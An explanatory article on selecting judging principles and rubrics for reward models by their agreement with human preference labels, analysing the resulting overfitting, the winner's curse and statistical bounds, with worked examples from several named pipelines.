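# Selecting judging principles by agreement with preference labels, and the risk of hidden overfitting in reward models

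## Preference labels, judging principles and the meaning of generalization

Selecting judging principles by agreement with preference labels is a way to build automatic evaluators of text written by language models. Developers start with pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They collect many candidate rules, such as "prefer the more concise response", count how often each rule picks the response that people picked, and keep the rules that agree most often. An evaluator then uses these rules to score new text, often to train another model. This method risks overfitting, because rules chosen for their match with one set of labels tend to match that set better than they match new labels, and the counts used to choose the rules do not show how large the difference is.

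### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a preference label, which marks the response that someone judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training models on people's judgments, uses these pairs as training data. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the pairs are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong.

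Preference datasets differ in how their labels are collected. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two of them. In PRISM, users rate responses on a scale from 1 to 100, while in COMMUNITY they choose the best of four. In both, users label responses from their own conversations with the models. Developers commonly reduce ratings to a winner and a loser, so a pair with a small rating difference counts as much as a pair with a large one.

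A reward model is a model that scores or compares responses, and developers use it to train or evaluate other models. The usual kind takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the two scores give the probability that response A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a given one is preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. In RLHF, a second model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the second model to raise those scores.

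A judge is a language model that does similar work by following a prompt with instructions for comparing or scoring responses. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and calls for a verdict of A, B or tie.

### Principles, rubrics and constitutions

That prompt leaves much unspecified, such as how much creativity makes up for an error. Developers who want more control write principles, each of which is a single criterion for preferring a response. A rubric is a set of principles for one prompt or task. Lambert prints a ten-item example for a request from a museum curator, which starts with the hard requirement that the answer contain exactly five artifacts and ends with softer items on style. A constitution is a list of principles meant to apply across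 many prompts. The word comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people wrote the principles and a language model used them to produce preference labels.

An invented example shows how principles work on a pair. Someone asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Response A is two sentences long: blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse in cold water and wash as usual. Response B has nine numbered steps, with quantities, waiting times and a warning about bleach. The user prefers A. Now take two principles:

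- Select the more concise response.
- Select the response that provides more detailed actionable steps.

The first bullet favours A, in line with the label, and the second favours B. Both are reasonable things to want. The wording about actionable steps comes from a list that a language model generated in experiments by Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Another item in their experiments favours the response with more specific hashtags, which is irrelevant to the wine stain.

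The clash also appears in real labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) derived constitutions from the choices of two groups of PRISM participants born in different parts of the world. One group's constitutions favoured concise responses, while the other's often favoured more detailed descriptions.

If one principle favors A and another favors B, the written list alone does not determine the decision. Clifford and colleagues use the term "executor" for the judge or voting rule that turns a list of principles into one decision. A simple executor takes a majority vote and breaks ties in a fixed way. Another gives the whole list to a language model and asks for a verdict. Across 18 combinations of dataset and model, a language-model judge and a majority vote with the same principles reached the same decision on only 73% of test pairs. Any score for a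 constitution therefore measures the list and its executor together.

### Agreement and coverage

Suppose a data set has n preference pairs, and yᵢ is the labelled response in pair i. A language model applies one principle to every pair and returns a vote vᵢ, which is A, B or "not applicable" (N/A). Two numbers summarize the result:

coverage = (number of pairs with vᵢ ≠ N/A) / n

agreement = (number of pairs with vᵢ = yᵢ) / (number of pairs with vᵢ ≠ N/A)

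Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and agreement is the share of those pairs on which it picks the labelled response. A reward model or an executor decides every pair, so its agreement is simply the number of matches divided by n. Coin flips would give 50%. (Clifford and colleagues use the word "accuracy" for the agreement of a principle and "reconstruction accuracy" for that of an executor.)

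A principle's agreement with the labels and its coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, mean little separately. Findeis and colleagues tested a handful of principles on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. A principle favouring numbered lists agreed with 73.4% of the labels where it applied, but it applied to only 12.2% of pairs, or about 79. A principle favouring overly long responses applied to 80.4% of pairs, or about 521, but agreed with only 52.2% of the labels there. High agreement can also rest on very few pairs. In one of the AlpacaEval runs by Clifford and colleagues, which used 520 training pairs, the 30 selected principles had a median agreement of 100% but a median coverage of 0.4%, or two pairs.

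### Training, selection and test data

Researchers usually divide labelled data by purpose. They use training data to set the weights of a reward model or as examples from which to propose principles. They use selection data to choose between the finished evaluators, and should use test data only to measure the chosen one.

The division guards against overfitting, in which an evaluator fits accidental features of the data used to build it, so its results improve on that data and get worse elsewhere. Reward models have enough parameters to memorize individual pairs, so developers have usually trained them on the data only once. This precaution is not always needed. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained for *RewardBench 2* had gone through the data twice.

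A list of 30 judging principles can overfit preference labels, even though it looks much harder to overfit than a neural network, because selecting the principles from a larger candidate pool is a form of fitting. The candidate pool contains every principle proposed before any were dropped. The selection set contains the labelled pairs used to choose which principles to keep. Fresh pairs are labelled pairs that were not used to propose, revise or select principles. Optimism is agreement on the selection set minus agreement on fresh pairs from the same source.

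Researchers often use the same labels for both training and selection. Findeis and colleagues drew 65 AlpacaEval pairs at random, used them to propose and select principles, and tested the result on 65 other pairs. They also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but they had only 9 labels from one user and 12 from the other, so they had none left for testing.

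### The sampling error of an agreement rate

Testing on fresh pairs removes the problem of fitting, but it still gives only an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The quantity of interest is the average over that population, which the test score estimates with some noise.

For agreement the noise is easy to work out. Each pair contributes 1 if the evaluator matches the label and 0 if it does not. If the true agreement is p, such a variable has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

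standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for 65 pairs and 2 points for 648. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or roughly 12 points for 65 pairs and 4 for 648. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. The value of p matters much less. At 70% agreement, the standard error for 65 pairs is still 5.7 points.

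For a single principle, n is the number of pairs it covers. The numbered-list principle agrees with 73.4% of labels on about 79 pairs, with a standard error of 5 points, so it is well above chance. The principle in favour of overly long responses agrees with 52.2%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. That is about one standard error above chance, so these labels are little evidence that it has any value on AlpacaEval. The formula fails for principles that cover only two pairs. If measured agreement is 100%, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, which implies perfect precision, even though a coin would match both labels a quarter of the time.

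The formula also assumes independent pairs, and preference data often violate this. A user who picks the best of four responses produces three pairs with the same prompt and the same winner. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between related items. On the reading test DROP, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. In the worst case, each cluster counts as one observation, so 648 pairs from 216 prompts count as only 216 observations, and the standard error at p = 0.5 rises from 2 points to 3.4.

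Judges also add some noise. Clifford and colleagues had a model apply the same principles to the same pairs twice. When it found a principle applicable both times, its two votes matched in about 80% of cases. Published scores often don't show any of this noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, observes that the field has mostly left them out and treated test scores as exact measurements.

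The simple formula also holds only if someone fixed the principle before looking at the labels, so it does not apply to the best of several hundred principles selected on those same labels.

### Three claims behind the word "generalizes"

Developers like to say that an evaluator generalizes. The statement can mean quite different things:

1. Same-source agreement: the evaluator agrees with labels on fresh pairs from the same source, with the same kinds of prompts, the same response-writing models and the same pool of annotators.
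2. Transfer: it also agrees with labels when the prompts, the response-writing models or the annotators are new.
3. Reliability under optimization: its scores remain a good guide to quality when developers train another model to score well on it.

Selection bias, the distortion that comes from choosing principles by their results, is directly relevant to same-source agreement. Randomly splitting one data set gives both parts similar prompts, models and annotators. If agreement is lower on the fresh pairs than on the selection set by more than sampling error, fitting and selection are therefore the natural explanation.

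Principles that agree with new labels from one source can still fail to transfer to another. A preference for brevity, for example, may predict the choices of people who like short answers but not those of people who want detail. PRISM was created partly to study such differences; a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that other datasets treat variation between users as noise. The two PRISM groups in the study by Findeis and colleagues seem to show this failure, since each group's constitution did well on its own labels and poorly on the other group's. But the groups supplied only 30 and 80 pairs, too few to split, so each constitution was tested on the same labels used to select it, while the other group's labels were new data. Some of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore come from inflated scores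 on the selection set.

The score must also remain reliable under optimization, because training pushes the model toward any response that scores highly, including responses unlike any in the labelled pairs. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimization, from overfitting. In over-optimization, the trained model does get better at raising the score, but the score was never quite the right measure.

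Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on their benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N sampling much better than results in RLHF training. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses (16 in their test). Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on this task. When they used 17 reward models for RLHF training, low scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similar results. Some of the highest scorers did little to improve the trained model because they derived from a different base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

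So success on fresh pairs from the same source does not show that a principle will transfer or stay reliable under optimization. It is still the first thing to test in practice, because a principle that matched its labels by luck gives no reason to expect success with new users or in a training run. The common way of building constitutions puts even this success in doubt. In Inverse Constitutional AI, for example, developers first use preference labels to select principles, then treat the labels' agreement with the resulting constitution as evidence that it captures what people prefer. It is unclear how much this agreement shows when developers kept the principles because they reproduce the labels.

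## How principles are kept or dropped by their agreement with labels

Developers can use preference labels to propose, revise and filter principles. To propose them, they show a language model which response won and ask for principles that would explain the choice. They then check whether each principle leads a judge to the winning response, and have the model rewrite those that don't. Finally, they can discard principles that disagree with the labels. In the wine stain example, a model that knows the user preferred the two-sentence answer might propose "select the response with clearer instructions". If a judge applies this principle and picks the nine-step answer, the developers can ask for a new version, such as "select the more concise response", or drop the principle. Each use of the labels fits the list more closely to the labeled pairs, so even a pipeline without a filter can overfit.

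Pipelines also differ in how much evidence they have for keeping or dropping a principle. Some search for principles that hold across a whole data set and test each one on dozens or hundreds of labelled pairs. Others write a separate rubric for each prompt and often have only one labelled pair to test it on.

### Selecting shared principles over many pairs

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, looks for the list of at most n principles with which a language model reproduces the largest share of the original labels. Nobody can search every possible list, so the algorithm approximates this goal in five steps:

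1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that may explain the choice. By default it works from two prompts. One of them tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, which helps to explain odd candidates such as the rule favouring overly long responses.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups rules with similar vectors.
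3. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the rest.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every training pair and votes for one response or for "None". The algorithm counts each rule's correct, incorrect and not-applicable votes.
5. The algorithm drops rules that do not help to reproduce the labels and, by default, rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, which was five in most of the experiments.

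The method uses labels to propose rules (step 1) and to filter them (steps 4 and 5), and no step revises a rule. Step 3 doesn't use the labels, so it may drop a good rule before anyone tests it. For this reason, Findeis and colleagues warn against using too few clusters.

The ranking in step 5 rewards coverage as well as agreement. For a principle that applies to k pairs and agrees with a share a of their labels,

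correct − incorrect = k(2a − 1)

On AlpacaEval, the numbered-list principle gets about 58 votes right and 21 wrong, for a net score of 37. The principle favouring overly long responses gets about 272 right and 249 wrong, for a net score of only 23, although it covers more than six times as many pairs. A principle that covers only two pairs and is right on both scores 2, but the 10% rule still removes it. Findeis and colleagues included that rule to avoid overly specific principles that do not generalize. The rule is easy to satisfy in a small data set, since with 65 training pairs a principle needs to apply to only seven.

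Ranking principles one at a time also ignores overlap, so two versions of the same idea can both reach the top. An optional extra round of clustering addresses this. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates images made by text-to-image models, uses a regression to choose the whole set at once. It starts with 256 labelled pairs, chosen for variety and for a clear preference as estimated by another reward model. A model that reads text and images explains each preference and turns the explanations into candidate principles.

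For every principle j and pair i, a judge then gives each image a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability of the answer "yes" when the judge checks the image against the principle. The difference between the two images' scores, Δsᵢⱼ, becomes an input to the regression, which finds the weights w that minimize

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Δsᵢⱼ))

Here zᵢ is 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The second term is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the weighted sum of scores as the reward. Suppose that under one principle the preferred image scores 0.9 and the other 0.4. A weight of 2 then gives the preferred image a one-point lead, or a predicted 73% chance of winning. The first term is an ℓ1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. If a principle predicts little, or repeats what another already contributes, giving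 it weight would add more to the penalty than it would improve the fit, so the regression sets its weight to exactly zero.

Kao and colleagues keep the N principles with the largest positive weights. They then find pairs that this set still ranks wrongly, ask a model what the set is missing, add the principles it suggests and run the regression again. They leave out any pair they have already picked more than four times, as it is probably noisy or unlearnable. The labels therefore affect which principles are kept, which pairs are used to find new ones and which pairs are left out, and every round uses the same 256 pairs.

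### Checking a rubric on the pair that produced it

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) creates a separate rubric for each prompt to build training data for a reward model. A language model reads the prompt and its responses, ranked by preference. It takes "hard rules", such as a length limit, from the prompt, and infers softer principles from the differences between better and worse responses. The model's instructions forbid rubric items that mention names, facts or topics from the example, so that the rubric can apply to other responses to the same prompt.

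A prompt with M ranked responses gives M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and a judge then uses the rubric to pick a winner in each. Liu and colleagues drop the rubric if the judge recovers fewer than half of the labels. For the remaining rubrics, they keep only the pairs that the judge got right, so agreement on the retained data is always 100%. For example, four responses give six pairs. If the judge gets four of them right, the rubric passes, and only those four go into the training set.

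When a data set supplies only one chosen and one rejected response, the judge has a single pair to compare, so meeting the threshold of 0.5 means getting that pair right. The check uses the same pair from which the model wrote the rubric. Liu and colleagues describe the judge as the same model that wrote the rubric, but in their settings they list GPT-4.1-Mini for writing and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for judging.

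Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, use the same test, which they call a preference-consistency constraint, but put more work into writing the rubric. A judge first examines each response in a pair on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as safety or logical consistency, and has to quote the passage behind each finding. A large model then writes a short rubric by contrasting the two analyses. A model judges the same pair with the rubric, and the developers keep it only if the verdict matches the label. They took their 3,000 pairs from the OpenRubrics data, so these pairs had probably already passed a similar check.

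Recovering the label of one pair is a weak test of a rubric, because a judge often agrees with the label without any rubric. In the AlpacaEval experiments by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the labels with no constitution. On such data, a rubric that had no influence on the judge would pass a single-pair check about 73% of the time. Rubrics with little influence also seem to be common. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured how much rubrics written by two small language models changed a judge's confidence in the labelled response, and most of the changes were close to zero. A single-pair filter therefore filters pairs as much as rubrics, because it tends to remove the pairs on which the judge disagrees with the label, whatever the rubric contains.

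C2 corrects for this by comparing the judge's verdict with and without the rubric. For each of 5,000 pairs, a model writes 16 rubrics without seeing the label. For each rubric r, Kawabata and Sugawara compute the margin

m(r) = log P(labelled response | r) − log P(other response | r)

where P is the probability that the judge gives to each verdict. They also compute the margin without a rubric, m₀. A rubric counts as helpful only if m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀, so the judge must pick the labelled response and favour it more strongly than it would have done alone. A rubric counts as misleading if m(r) is less than both 0 and m₀. Kawabata and Sugawara keep the strongest rubric of each kind, and drop any pair that lacks one or the other.

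For nearly every pair, 16 attempts were enough to produce at least one helpful rubric, which led the judge to the labelled response, and one misleading rubric, which led it to the opposite verdict. This was true of 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs (98%) with Tulu3-8B-SFT as the base model and 4,648 (93%) with Qwen3-8B. The remaining pairs had to be dropped. A developer who samples enough rubrics can therefore find one to support almost any label, including a wrong one.

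C2 trains on both helpful and misleading rubrics. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and a second learns to judge pairs and recognize misleading rubrics. When the second model classifies a new rubric as misleading, it judges the pair without that rubric.

### Revising a rubric until it recovers the label

Developers can also repair a rubric that fails the check. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Auto-Rubric, a method separate from AutoRubric-T2I. A model writes a rubric for one labelled pair, and a judge applies it to that pair. If the judge picks the rejected response, the model revises the rubric and the judge tries again. This repeats until the judge's choice matches the label, or for at most ten rounds.

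Agreement on the source pairs passes 90% within three to five rounds. The loop runs until the judge agrees with the label, so it would produce high agreement on those pairs even if many of the revisions were arbitrary. Xie and colleagues, however, take the agreement as a sign that the loop extracts a high-quality signal from each pair.

The next step removes redundant principles from the pool, and it uses no labels. It relies on a quantity called the coding rate:

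C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E contains the embedding vectors of the principles in a set R, |R| is the number of principles, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. C roughly measures how widely the vectors spread out. For a single principle whose vector has length 1, C is ½ log 5, or about 0.80. Adding an unrelated principle, with a vector of the same length at right angles to the first, raises C to ½ log 9, or about 1.10. Adding an exact duplicate of the first principle instead leaves C at 0.80. The algorithm repeatedly adds the principle that increases C the most, and stops when further additions barely increase it.

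Xie and colleagues ran this procedure on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, in batches of ten pairs. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the procedure stopped after the seventh. By then, 70 pairs had produced about 60 principles, which the final step grouped under five headings.

Auto-Rubric uses preference labels to propose and revise principles, but not to make the final choice among them. Xie and colleagues define their goal as finding the subset of the pool that is most accurate on the training pairs, but their algorithm selects for variety instead. This removes one source of selection bias, although the revision loop has already fitted each rubric to its own pair.

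Auto-Rubric states that Inverse Constitutional AI often lacks verification. This is misleading, because both methods check their output against labels. Inverse Constitutional AI tests each principle on all the training pairs, while Auto-Rubric tests each rubric only on the pair it came from.

### What the pipelines discard and what they report

| Pipeline | Candidates generated | Candidates discarded | Labelled pairs behind each decision | Data behind the headline score |
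|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Several principles per pair | Near-duplicates, principles with low coverage or no net benefit, then all but the top n | All training pairs (65 for AlpacaEval) | 65 other pairs for AlpacaEval; the selection set itself for synthetic data, Chatbot Arena and PRISM |
| OpenRubrics | One rubric per prompt | Rubrics and pairs for which the judge misses the label | One, if there are only two responses | Outside benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench |
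| CDRRM | One rubric for each of 3,000 pairs | Rubrics with which the judge misses the label | One | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB |
| Auto-Rubric | One rubric for each of 70 pairs, with up to ten rounds of revision | Redundant principles, leaving about 60 | One for revision, none for the final selection | RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench |
| AutoRubric-T2I | A pool from 256 pairs, plus additions in each round | Principles with zero or negative weight, then all but the top N | 256 | MMRB2, plus test data from the two training sources |
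| C2 | 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs | About 88% of rubrics and 2–7% of pairs | One | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench |

The papers tend to give the rule for discarding candidates rather than the number discarded, so the column for the share discarded is the hardest to fill. C2 is an exception, starting from 80,000 rubrics and keeping 9,806 with one base model and 9,296 with the other.

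The last column is important for a fair reading of these methods. Filtering training data is different from reporting a score. Liu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, do not present the 100% agreement of their retained pairs as a result. They use the pairs to train two models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that judges responses with it. Their 8-billion-parameter version averages 70.1% across ten benchmark categories, compared with 61.7% for the best competing 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmark labels played no part in the filter, so the circular check cannot inflate these scores directly. (Benchmark items that leak into training data would be a separate problem.)

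The filter can still influence the trained judge, because the trained judge never sees the pairs on which the filtering judge disagreed with the label. Some of those labels are presumably mistakes. Others may reflect something people want that the filtering judge does not favour, and a new judge could learn the most from those pairs.

Several of the scores reported in Inverse Constitutional AI come from the same data used to select the principles. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions for individual Chatbot Arena users may overfit, and accept this because they want to explain the choices in that data set rather than predict new ones. They were more careful in their study of annotator biases, where they generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and measured those again on more than 13,000 pairs.

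### Evidence that filtering helps

The designers filter principles mainly to remove noise. A model asked to explain a choice will always produce some explanation, and Liu and colleagues note in *OpenRubrics* that not every rubric captures what people preferred. Their appeal to human judgment applies to only part of the data, because two existing reward models ranked the responses to science and medical prompts.

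A bad rubric can make a judge agree with the labels less often than it would with no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade rubrics from 1 to 5 for 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench. Without a rubric, a judge based on Qwen3-8B agreed with 61.0% of the labels. Rubrics with high grades raised this to 74.7%, and rubrics with low grades reduced it to 49.3%. Filtering rubrics by grade would probably help less on new pairs, because GPT-5 based its grades partly on how well each rubric separated the chosen response from the rejected one in the same pair.

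Findeis and colleagues tested selection more directly by replacing steps 4 and 5 with a random draw from the clustered principles. They used AlpacaEval with every label reversed, so the constitution had to make the judge choose responses it would normally reject. Agreement on separate test pairs fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, more than variation between the six runs would explain. On three synthetic data sets, agreement fell by 23 to 53 points. The synthetic scores came from the same 30 pairs that the algorithm had used to select principles, so part of the full method's advantage there may be overfitting.

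The AlpacaEval result is good evidence that selection can find principles that work on new pairs, but the task was unusual. With the original labels, GPT-4o reached 68.5% agreement with a selected constitution and 72.6% without one. Its judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences, which left little for a constitution to add.

Selection made less difference in AutoRubric-T2I. Kao and colleagues started from the rules of an earlier method, AutoRule, and added their own components one by one. The ℓ1 regression raised agreement on MMRB2, an outside benchmark for image preferences, by 0.1 or 0.4 points, depending on the source of the training pairs. Allowing only positive weights added another 0.9 or 1.4 points. The full system gained 3.4 or 6.0 points in total, so most of the improvement came from better starting pairs and from new principles proposed in later rounds.

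Xie and colleagues separated the effect of checking labels from the effect of revision itself, with Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Revision without checking the label | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| Revision until the judge recovers the label | 82.3% | 88.1% |

They conclude that only checking against the label gives reliable results. That fits the RM-Bench scores, where revision with the check scored 2.3 points higher than revision without it. On RewardBench 2 the difference was just 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. Selecting principles by coding rate, which removes repetition without using labels, beat random selection by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 points on RM-Bench. In this pipeline, removing repetition helped about as much as checking against the labels.

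The single-pair filters in *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* have less support, because the published comparisons do not isolate them. In *OpenRubrics*, the trained 8-billion-parameter system scores 12.4 points higher than its base model prompted to write rubrics and judge with them, but that gain combines the effects of fine-tuning, the contrast between responses and the filter. In *CDRRM*, the average over three benchmarks is 76.4% without rubrics, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the full method. The increase from 79.0% to 85.8% measures the value of analysing both responses before writing the rubric.

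In another experiment, *CDRRM* randomly deleted one to three items from each rubric in existing training data and retrained the reward model. Validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points, which suggests that many of the items contributed nothing. A filter that checks only the final verdict cannot find such items, because one useful principle is enough for the whole rubric to pass.

Rubrics that fail a filter can be useful too. When Kawabata and Sugawara trained C2 without the misleading rubrics, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 64.5% to 60.9% with Tulu3-8B-SFT and from 83.5% to 80.7% with Qwen3-8B. Removing any of the other components they tested lowered accuracy less. Pipelines that delete failed rubrics lose these examples of what a judge should ignore.

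## Why the principles that survive selection look better than they are

A principle's measured agreement depends partly on how well it matches people's preferences in general and partly on luck with the pairs in the selection set. Lucky principles are more likely to pass the filter, but their luck does not carry over to new pairs. The principles that pass therefore tend to agree less with new labels, even if the developers counted every vote correctly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends heavily on how many labelled pairs are used to test each principle, and less on how many principles are tested.

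### Filtering coin flips

Suppose that 100 candidate principles have nothing to do with what people prefer. Each applies to 20 pairs and has a 50% chance of matching any label. The developers keep every principle that is right on at least 13 of its 20 pairs, a cutoff of 65%. The chance that a coin-flip principle passes is

P(X ≥ 13) = Σₖ₌₁₃²⁰ C(20, k) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. About 13 principles survive, and on average they match 68% of the labels. On fresh pairs they would match 50%. The optimism is 18 points, and all of it comes from selection, since nobody reworded a principle to fit the labels.

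With 200 pairs per principle and the same 65% cutoff, a principle no better than a coin flip must be right on at least 130 pairs to survive. The chance of that is about 1 in 75,000, so almost certainly none of the 100 survive. The standard error falls from 11 percentage points with 20 pairs to 3.5 with 200, so a score of 65% is 4.2 standard errors above chance instead of 1.3.

Principles with low coverage are therefore much more likely to pass a fixed cutoff by luck. If 400 principles each covered two pairs and had a 50% chance of matching each label, about 100 would score perfectly, so the perfect median agreement in Clifford and colleagues' AlpacaEval run is weak evidence.

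The bias can occur even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a candidate whose true value is one standard error below the cutoff. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its score exceeds its true value by 1.5 standard errors on average. A larger pool makes it more likely that at least one such candidate passes.

### Filtering with one pair per rubric

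The single-pair filters in *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* are an extreme case. Imagine 1,000 rubrics, each tested on one labelled pair. Half are sound and lead the judge to the labelled response 90% of the time. The other half are uninformative and do so 50% of the time. The filter keeps 450 sound rubrics and 250 uninformative ones. These 700 rubrics agree with 100% of their own labels by construction, but their expected agreement with fresh labels is

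(450 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5) / 700 ≈ 76%

Without the filter it would have been 70%, so the filter improved the rubrics by 6 points. Their agreement with the labels used to select them overstates their quality by 24 points.

Even this example overstates how well the filter works, because it assumes that an uninformative rubric passes only half the time. That would be reasonable if the model wrote the rubric without knowing which response won, but in both pipelines it sees the preferences first and can simply describe the winner. Any two responses differ in length, layout or tone, and a rubric that favours whatever the winner has will usually pass. *OpenRubrics* bans topic-specific items, but rubrics can still use these general features. If uninformative rubrics passed 90% of the time, like the sound ones, the filter would keep equal numbers of both, and agreement with fresh labels would stay at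 70%.

Revision has a similar effect. If a model can keep rewriting a failed rubric for up to ten attempts, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, an uninformative rubric will pass 99.9% of the time.

### The expected winner and regression to the mean

Some pipelines rank principles and keep the best. Suppose K candidates all have the same true agreement p, each is tested on n pairs, and their errors are independent. The expected score of the winner is then roughly

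p + m_K √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here m_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang give values of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, and for 100 candidates it is 2.51. (Many derivations use √(2 ln K) instead, which is accurate only for very large pools. For 100 candidates it gives 3.03.)

If 100 principles each agree with the preference labels only half the time, by chance, the best-scoring one should still score about 78% on 20 pairs, 66% on 65 pairs and 56% on 500 pairs. The number of candidates matters less than the number of pairs. Raising the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 increases m_K, the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, only from 2.51 to 3.85, while using a hundredth as many pairs makes the standard error of each score ten times as large.

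Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of true agreement across the pool and e the standard error of each measurement. The reliable share of the differences in measured agreement is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If both the true values and the errors are roughly normal, a principle that scores d points above the pool's average has an expected true lead of h² × d points. This is regression to the mean. Hu and Tang derive this formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring versions, and note that animal breeders have long used the same equation. The offspring of selected parents keep only a fraction of their parents' lead over the herd. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse.

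As an example, take a pool of 100 principles with an average true agreement of 55% and a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Pairs per principle | Standard error | h² | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.1 points | 0.17 | 86% | 60% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.67 | 70% | 65% |

In both rows the winner is better than the average candidate, so selection helps. With 20 pairs, however, the winner's score is about 25 points too high. The extra labels reduce the overstatement to 5 points and lead to a better choice. A developer who looked only at the winning scores would prefer the first row, which has the worse principle.

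### A bound for any choice from a fixed pool

These formulas depend on assumptions about how the candidates differ. Learning theory offers a guarantee that does not, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive in two steps. The first step is Hoeffding's inequality. For one principle fixed in advance and tested on n independent pairs, the chance that measured and true agreement differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The second step is the union bound: the chance that at least one of K principles is off by more than t is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives

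t = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

(Hardt and Recht give a slightly looser version, with n in place of 2n.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every principle in the pool has a true agreement within t of its measured agreement. The guarantee therefore covers whichever principle the developers choose, for whatever reason.

With 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, t is about 6 points for a single principle fixed in advance and 9 points for a choice among 100 principles. If the developers may choose any 30 of the 100, each possible list counts as a candidate. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ such lists, so t rises to 25 points.

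The true error is usually much smaller than the union bound. The bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two candidates ever failed together, but two lists that share 29 principles make nearly the same decisions and are lucky on nearly the same pairs. Hardt and Recht use this kind of similarity to help explain why models tested on the same benchmark overfit less than the worst case allows. The bound also covers the luckiest possible list, which a pipeline that ranks principles one at a time never searches for. If some candidates are clearly better than the rest, luck has little influence on which one wins.

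Still, a list can overfit much more than its individual principles do. Suppose all 100 principles are independent coin flips that apply to all 500 pairs, and the developers keep the 30 with the highest agreement. On average, those 30 score only 2.6 points above their true agreement rate of 50%. If the developers then combine them by majority vote, the small advantages add up, and the list agrees with about 61% of the selection labels but would agree with only 50% on fresh pairs. The list's optimism is 11 points, which is less than half the bound but four times the optimism of a typical principle in it. Hardt and Recht describe the same effect with random classifiers. If only those that beat chance are kept and combined by vote, the gap grows with the square root of the number of classifiers.

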